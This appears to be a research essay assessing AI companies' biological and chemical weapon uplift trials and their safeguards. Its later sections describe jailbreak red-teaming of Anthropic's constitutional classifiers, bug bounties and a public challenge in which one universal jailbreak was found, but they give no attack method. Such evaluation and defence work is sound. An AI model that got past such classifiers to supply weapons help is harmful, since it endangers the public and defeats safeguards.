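| Mythos Preview | Biology PhD graduates | Catastrophic scenario | Contrast with experts' scenarios | Critical shortcomings in every plan | Evidence against help with novel weapons |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | No trial | | | | Red-teaming, long tasks and knowledge tests instead |
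| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Five teams of three | Catastrophic scenario | None described | Critical gaps in every plan | Evidence in a close call on novel weapons |
| Mythos 5 | 10 PhD chemists | Novel chemical agent | 3 of the 10, internet only | "Significant" uplift, no ratio | Same |

Anthropic also ran a wet-lab pilot in 2024 with eight participants, some of whom had Claude while the others had only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. The pilot could hardly have shown much either way, because it had so few participants, its protocols were fairly basic, and the control group did well enough to leave Claude little room to help. Anthropic later co-sponsored a much larger laboratory study.

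### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2025, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company had promised in 2023 to withhold certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them, and that Opus 4 was the first real test of that promise.

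Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" evaluations, in which a low enough score lets the company conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score means only that the company can't rule the ability out. Showing that the model has it takes stronger evidence, which typically involves trials with people.

For the trial, Anthropic hired participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, along with its extended reasoning and research tools, but received no advice on how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

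The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42% ± 11%. The uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The previous model, Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 when Deloitte applied its updated rubric. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which Anthropic considered close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

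The small groups make that caution easy to defend. An approximate 95% interval for a ratio of two averages comes from its logarithm:

ln U ± 1.96 × √( (s₁/m₁)²/n₁ + (s₀/m₀)²/n₀ )

Here m is a group's average score, s its standard deviation and n its size, with 1 for the model group and 0 for the control group. If Anthropic's ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the interval for Opus 4 runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, extending well above the limit, and the interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below it. Anthropic did not present this calculation, but it matches the company's decisions about the two models. If the ± figures are standard errors instead, the data are much less informative, and the interval for Opus 4 runs from below 1 to above 7.

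With a control average of 25%, no result could have reached the upper limit, the level Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 4. Anthropic's alternative mark was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could still leave Anthropic unable to rule out the threshold.

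Anthropic does not mention random assignment or blind grading in its account of the trial, and both matter a lot when each group has fewer than a dozen people. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version of the model, probably weaker than the released one. But the 38-point gap between Opus 4 and the control group is large for a trial of this kind, and much larger than anything OpenAI found with GPT-4.

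The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a positive sign of ASL-3 ability, and 0.72 on another, in the uncertain range. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. That was one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have caused concern.

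Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution and left Sonnet 4 at the lower level. ASL-3 included better protection against theft of the model and narrowly targeted measures to stop people using it to develop weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the company's evaluations supported the decision. The trial is weak evidence that Opus 4 could take a novice all the way to a weapon, but it was quite a good reason to no longer be sure that it couldn't, which was all Anthropic's policy required.

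### Trials with PhD-level participants

Once its leading models had ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had less need to measure how much they helped novices. The next threshold, ASL-4, concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also describes Anthropic shifting its attention to whether models can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

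In the virology trial, PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the task and the rubric. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered that it would treat either of two results as an important signal: an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group with the model. Neither result occurred, as the uplift was 1.97 and the group averaged 5.8 critical failures. The uplift had been 1.82 for Opus 4 in an earlier round and 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7.

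A result of 1.97 against a limit of 2 is not meaningfully different from 2.03. Anthropic described the limits as highly conservative, because a protocol with even one critical failure would probably not work and the ability to write a protocol may poorly predict the ability to carry it out. It also asked more virologists for their views and said it might change the limits.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the number of critical failures that would count as a signal from 4.5 to 1.8, after further analysis and discussions with experts. Since a more capable model leads to fewer failures, the change made the signal harder to trigger. Anthropic argued that the new figure better represented the obstacles people would meet when trying to turn a complex protocol into real laboratory work. That is reasonable if almost any critical failure ruins a protocol.

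The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures and would not have crossed either limit. It did matter for the next major model, Mythos Preview. The online summary *RSP Evaluations* reports that the model's users averaged 4.3 failures, which would have crossed the original limit but not the revised one. Another summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports an average of 11.6 for the internet-only group. People with the model therefore made fewer than half as many critical errors, though four are still enough to make a protocol fail.

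The virology results don't show a clear trend from one model to the next. Participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, so the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could reflect the shorter time. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 also changed between system cards, with the average score going from 0.668 to 0.61 and the number of failures from 5.8 to 5.6. For the earlier rounds, Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each group's score by its control group's, because this removes some of the effect of the time limit. For Opus 4.6, its written results compared the scores of people using different Claude models and did not state a ratio.

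The second Opus 4.6 trial tested whether the model could act as an "expert creative biologist" and raise good researchers to the level of the world's best. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some could use Claude, while the rest had only the internet. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently.

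Anthropic preregistered that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group. But the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so Anthropic concluded that the model sped up research and brainstorming but did not provide the creative leap a new biological threat would require.

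Doubling a very poor score still leaves a poor plan, so requiring full success as well as uplift avoids relying on a ratio alone. The requirement also makes the conclusion depend on a handful of expert judgements. Anthropic found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using Opus 4.5, but a trial this small could easily miss one. With ten people in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

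Anthropic gave these trials more weight than it had given the Opus 4 trial. By February 2026, Claude had done so well on the company's automated biology tests that the tests could no longer rule out ASL-4 abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on uplift trials and expert red-teaming. It decided that Opus 4.6 did not need ASL-4 safeguards but warned that the margin was shrinking.

### Mythos and the fading control arm

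In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. By then Anthropic had replaced its ASL thresholds for chemical and biological weapons with two new ones. CB-1 covers giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as possibly meeting CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards, but concluded that it did not meet CB-2.

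Besides the virology trial, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview's help. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts using the model in a separate red-teaming exercise consistently reached largely feasible scenarios, which suggested that the model helped skilled people more than it made up for a lack of skill. This comparison can't show how much the model contributed to the experts' success, because they might have done nearly as well without it.

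Anthropic admitted that, read literally, its CB-2 threshold already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, since they gave skilled teams "significant help" by making them more productive. The company said this reading did not match the danger it had in mind. By June, it had changed the threshold to whether a model could functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. This changed what a trial would need to find, because doubling PhD biologists' scores is arguably significant help but is little evidence of whether a team can now do without one of the few people in the world who could lead such a project.

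The new wording may partly explain why Anthropic's June trials relied less on control groups. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and someone highly experienced with language models, and asked them to develop a catastrophic biological scenario. It did not mention any team working without the model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but self-reported uplift depends on people's estimates of what they could have done alone. Experts found critical gaps in every plan.

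The chemistry trial did have a control group. Seven PhD chemists worked with the model, and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift but gave no scores in its account. With only three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could shift the comparison considerably.

The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a harmless exercise in which everyone had Mythos 5. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

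Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but generalists would take the top two places one time in five if both kinds of team were equally good. The graders could only estimate the time saved, because no team did the task without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and a later model, Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists'.

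Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel weapon. Anthropic therefore added safeguards beyond those it used for CB-1.

Anthropic listed uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but in the exercises it reported, every participant had the model, so there was no control group. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic also had its own science fellows act as red-teamers for the first time, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

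### When Anthropic leaves trials out

Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after Mythos Preview. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the company said that a model that does not advance the frontier may not need an uplift trial, because the result would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. This reasoning fits Opus 4.7, since Anthropic already had results for the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says that model did not advance the company's frontier either.

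The company applied the same policy to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it used only automated tests for chemical and biological risk because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier. For Sonnet 5.5, the company relied partly on its conclusion that the more capable Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2.

This is a sensible way to use a limited testing budget, provided that the stronger model's trial was informative and the weaker model is weaker at the relevant biology. Overall capability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on most tests, but it beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The policy also makes each frontier trial more important, because a mistake in one can carry over to several later releases.

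### How the classifiers work

The classifiers in Anthropic's ASL-3 and CB-1 protections use a design the company calls constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the process starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and prohibited kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and rewrites them in different languages and styles, including those of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new training data.

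One classifier reads the user's request before the model answers. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. A disguised request might get past the first classifier, but the model still has to produce the dangerous information in a readable form, which gives the second a chance to catch it. Anthropic aims these classifiers at a narrow class of content so that ordinary biology questions go through.

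### The 2025 red-teaming and public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers with a bug bounty. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions, but nobody found one.

That prototype was impractical to release because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by a language model. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

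The thousands of hours of human attack and the low refusal rate come from two different systems, so these results don't show that a single system withstood those attacks while rarely refusing legitimate users. The 4.4% success rate comes from artificial attempts, not from human attackers.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the lighter version for a week. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with a prohibited question about chemical weapons. The 339 people who took part spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

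The public challenge required only slightly more effort than the first bounty, but its participants found a universal jailbreak and the bounty's did not. They may have been more skilled, or the lighter classifiers may have been easier to defeat, and the results don't show which. Either way, the public challenge is better evidence about the kind of system a company could afford to run. Finding the jailbreak took a large crowd several days, which would deter a casual attacker but not necessarily an organized group.

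### Newer classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its output classifier evaluates each answer together with the request. The earlier one evaluated the answer alone, so it could miss content that looked harmless out of context. To save computing power, a lightweight first stage checks all traffic, partly using signals from inside the model, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more computation.

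The new design added roughly 1% to computing costs and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None of them got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is better evidence than the 2025 prototype provided, because the same design had both a low refusal rate and resistance to human attackers. However, the red-teamers spent less than half as many hours on it as the public had spent on the 2025 challenge, so the lack of a universal jailbreak does not prove that the new design is stronger.

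In 2026, Anthropic applied more robust classifiers with better coverage to Mythos Preview. In June, it released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with additional classifiers that restrict frontier biology research as well as requests about weapons. When one of these classifiers detects a restricted topic in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead and the app notifies the user. Companies that connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal unless they set up a similar fallback. Vetted biologists can apply for access to the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5.

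This arrangement limits how much of the model's ability the public can use, while still letting most people get some answer. It hinders researchers whose legitimate work resembles a novel weapons project. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards. It also recognized that classifiers could not stop someone who stole the model. It thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards.

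Anthropic used the broader restrictions for Opus 5.5 but gave Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 only the narrower protections it had used for Opus 5, because it considered these two models considerably weaker at the skills needed for novel weapons. A user who jailbreaks one of the smaller models therefore has fewer layers of protection to defeat but gets less help.

### The private bounty

Anthropic now runs a private bounty that pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, more than twice the top reward in its first exercise. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Paying for every new jailbreak gives people a reason to keep looking after the first success, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty reserved its main prize for the first person to succeed. Mythos Preview was not publicly available, and Anthropic planned to run the bounty on its generally available models, which would test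 its classifiers but not Mythos Preview directly.

Anthropic cites the bounty as one of the protections that keep the risk from its models low. As with OpenAI's bounty, outside readers can't judge how much it contributes without figures on what participants have found. The classifiers are a serious obstacle if participants find one universal jailbreak a year, but if they find one a week, the classifiers mostly give Anthropic time to notice and respond. The agreement also prevents a participant from warning the public if the company is slow to fix a problem.

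After the 2025 challenge, Anthropic published the number of participants, their estimated hours, how many succeeded and what it paid them, without explaining how to repeat the attacks. If it regularly published similar figures for the private bounty, readers could see whether universal jailbreaks are becoming harder to find as models become more capable.

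## Google DeepMind and the shared laboratory trial

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, part of its evidence on biological risk came from a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. Active Site had spent that summer testing whether AI models could help novices do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. This is the trial by Hong and colleagues, discussed earlier, in which success rates were low. Participants used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results could inform all three companies.

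### How the trial worked

Google's report calls the organization Panoplia Laboratories, which METR (2026) says was Active Site's earlier name. METR evaluates AI models, and its researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. The trial cost $1.9 million. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

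The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, so AI companies were helping to pay for a test of their own products. The forum promised in *Latest from the FMF* that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on that board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it, and staff from six developers helped with design and operations. Hong and colleagues limited the room for influence by registering their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used the models.

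The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. After everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the internet-only arm.

From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. All the materials were low-risk, and the team kept the tasks biologically separate so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous.

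Participants in the model arm started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. They got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Participants in the internet-only arm could watch videos, search scientific databases and read discussion forums, but could not post questions or send messages. Four people in that arm admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

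The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring RNA. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them across the arms, so the staff assessing them did not know which arm each sample came from.

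### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The team calculated the range of uncertainty around each arm's rate with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when few people succeed. For a success rate p among n people, the 95% limits are:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ), where z = 1.96

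The intervals were 2.0–12.6% for the model arm and 2.8–14.5% for the internet-only arm, which overlap almost completely. The difference between the arms was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9 and a one-sided p-value of 0.76.

The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. The success rates below come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios come from the full paper.

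| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

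The clearest difference was in cell culture, which people with models finished about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite significant in the full sample (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, which was a significant difference (p = 0.025). This analysis is weaker because it drops people after random assignment, although the two arms lost similar numbers. The team also tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the significant result could be due to chance.

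Hong and colleagues then divided the four laboratory tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model arm than of the other arm reached each step, except the last one in DNA assembly. A statistical model of how far people got gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each step counts only people who completed the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task tends to carry through to the end.

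Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models lowered their estimates of how much the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have made a difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why the null result leaves room for uplift

The tasks were much harder than the team expected when it designed the trial. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core tasks, while experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the team's expected rates, about 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, so the comparison depended on nine successful people.

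At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each arm.

The most useful summary is the interval for the ratio of success rates, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models that cut a novice's chances to about a quarter and with models that multiply them by about two and a half. By the standard Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, the trial would rule out their example of a fivefold increase but not a doubling. This is informative because many experts had expected a large effect and were surprised by the result.

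To get a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences in people's ability. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. I think this is the best available guess about mid-2025 models, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

Average results also obscure the most capable people, who matter most because an attacker could be one of them. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at virus production and at DNA assembly had otherwise been unrelated, only one or two people in the internet-only arm would have completed everything, but five did. A few capable people evidently did well at several tasks, and participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell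 culture. The trial was too small to show how much AI helps the most capable people in particular.

Real attackers would also face different conditions. The trial may have understated the danger, because they might have a year instead of 156 hours, or more practice at getting useful answers from a model. In the trial, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. But the trial's tasks also appear to have been easier than a real project, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or carry one task's product into the next.

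### Wrong advice and tacit knowledge

A popular explanation for the null result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot easily put into words. Hong and colleagues thought this was partly right. They suggested that sterile technique and judging cell health by eye might be easier to learn from demonstrations, which would explain the popularity of YouTube. But they also noticed that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

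On 6 November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examines those mistakes more closely. They used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what participants did in the DNA assembly task. Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a library of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. A model with enough context should be able to help with this step, because it involves only reading and comparing sequences.

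Choosing the right fragments was harder than the original analysis suggested. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials, it counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but many of them had asked for several fragments, of which only some were correct. Because only 12 completed the task, most of the failures had seemed to happen at the bench. However, the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of fragments in their last attempt, and another four had the right fragments but used the wrong method.

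That left 29 people with a workable plan. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% rate implied by the original count. If good advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model arm, compared with 18% of the internet-only arm. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably also better at laboratory work.

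Bad advice therefore explains a good part of the failure at DNA assembly. The hands-on barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, though some may have run out of time. To measure how much harm the advice did, researchers would also need to compare these choices with those of people who used the internet alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped much better with poorly written questions. The second improvement matters a lot for novices, who often don't know which details to include. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but the comparison tested the models' advice, not what people could do with it. Studies of computer-based biology tasks have already found larger gains for novices.

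A week earlier, the same SecureBio group had challenged the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone, but that learning to follow a protocol reliably takes weeks to months and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

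The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet-only arm learned to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year. These examples are less persuasive because most of those students had teachers, which an attacker working alone would lack. The low success rates for virus production also suggest that unaided beginners who learn basic skills are still unlikely to master harder tasks within eight weeks.

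The dispute affects how much reassurance anyone should take from the trial, because a better model will not remove the need for months of hands-on practice, but a developer can correct wrong advice in its next release.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also examined how people use AI in lab work. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over about three days, each person tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. OpenAI provided access to the models.

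On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed every stage, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without. If the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a final result at least this favourable to AI half the time. With two successes in the control group, even five out of five in the AI group would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

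The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which further blurred the comparison. The study is useful mainly for what the researchers observed, including two problems that a question set would probably miss. In early practice runs, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features gave volunteers repeated instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model largely avoided that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

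The team concluded that the control group found the task too easy to leave much room for uplift. Active Site had the opposite problem, because its core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them. A pilot large enough to estimate the success rate without AI would help researchers avoid both problems.

### How Google used the trial

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites preliminary results from the Active Site trial, three months before the full paper came out. The report assesses whether the model had reached Google's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model reaches that threshold if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

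Besides the trial, Google used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming by experts, who compared the model's answers at each stage of a scenario with a written summary of what the internet offered. That baseline addresses one of Vaccaro and colleagues' complaints about red-teaming, but it does not replace a control group. Google found that the model mostly saved time and that its answers lacked the detail or novelty an attacker would need. Outside testers similarly thought the model could save time for technically trained users but offered little to people with less training and sometimes hindered them.

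Google acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial could not isolate that model's effect because participants switched freely between different companies' models. Gemini models produced about a third of the model-generated text. The trial also tested only novices, while Google's threshold could cover people with more skill.

The gap between the two models matters most for DNA assembly, where the null result was least applicable to Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported a notable improvement over its previous best model on Cloning Scenarios, a set of questions about planning this kind of work. Bad planning advice was one of the main reasons that people with mid-2025 models failed in the trial. Google did not have the reanalysis at the time, but the benchmark result was a reason for caution.

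Google had also recently changed how it judged the risk. Under the previous version of its framework, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning for this threshold. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well on the biology tests Google described, but did not set off the warning under the new version. Google said the new version better matched real-world harm. That may be right, but because the framework changed, the lack of a warning does not show that the newer model was less capable. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

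Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reported no new trial. Google again found the model below the warning level, but said it could provide "highly accurate and actionable information", whereas Gemini 3 Pro's information had been "occasionally actionable". According to Google, the new model still left out necessary detail at critical stages. These results apply to the Gemini 3 series and cannot establish how much help the later Gemini 4 would give a novice. Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) again that April.

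### Google's jailbreak testing

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card contains little evidence about resistance to biological jailbreaks. Google's automated tests checked whether the model followed its content policies in text, in several languages and in response to images. The results differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by no more than about a third of a percentage point. These tests can detect whether a model has become more permissive in general, but they do not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

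Specialists from outside the model's development team also tested it by hand. Google DeepMind reported that the model met its child-safety requirements and performed much like its predecessor on content safety overall. The card does not give a success rate for biological jailbreaks, the number of testers or the hours they spent. Readers therefore cannot compare the model's safeguards with those that withstood Anthropic's 1,700 hours of red-teaming, or with the OpenAI safeguards that the UK AI Security Institute broke.

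Google pays outsiders up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for finding flaws in its AI products, but jailbreaks did not qualify when it launched the programme in October 2025. The programme covered security problems, such as an attack that makes an AI assistant leak private data or take an action its user did not authorize. Google asked people to report harmful answers through the products' feedback tools instead. Someone who found a universal biological jailbreak for Gemini therefore could not have earned a reward from this programme, although they could have earned one from OpenAI or Anthropic for a similar jailbreak of those companies' models.

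### Making shared trials routine

A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the Active Site trial, and companies launched four new frontier models during the experiment. A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes a separate series of shared trials, perhaps two a year, to show whether the quicker tests used at each release measure the right things. DNA assembly would be a good place to start, since researchers could check whether better scores on planning questions lead to more successful experiments.

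METR considers experienced staff harder to find than money for such trials. It estimates that this one cost more than the Virology Capabilities Test, which cost $0.4 million, but less than LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, which cost $2.9 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding a model is fairly cheap. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, because researchers would have to recruit scarce specialists and decide what counts as success on a new research problem.

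Periodic trials also leave a gap in which a dangerous model could already be in use. METR accepts that risk only when a developer can strengthen the safeguards after release and the likely harm in the meantime is tolerable. A company cannot strengthen the safeguards once people can download the model and run it themselves.

Active Site plans to repeat the trial and says the method could extend to PhD students and other laboratory skills. In September 2026, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* summarized a Financial Times report on companies' efforts to reduce the threat. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies expanding their biological testing. METR advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial finds a large effect, because classifiers can take months to build.

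## Uplift trials on computer-based tasks, and the dispute over whom to test

At about the same time as the Active Site trial, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help novices with biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they estimated that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Most of the team worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They named no outside funder in their acknowledgements.

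### The computer-based trial

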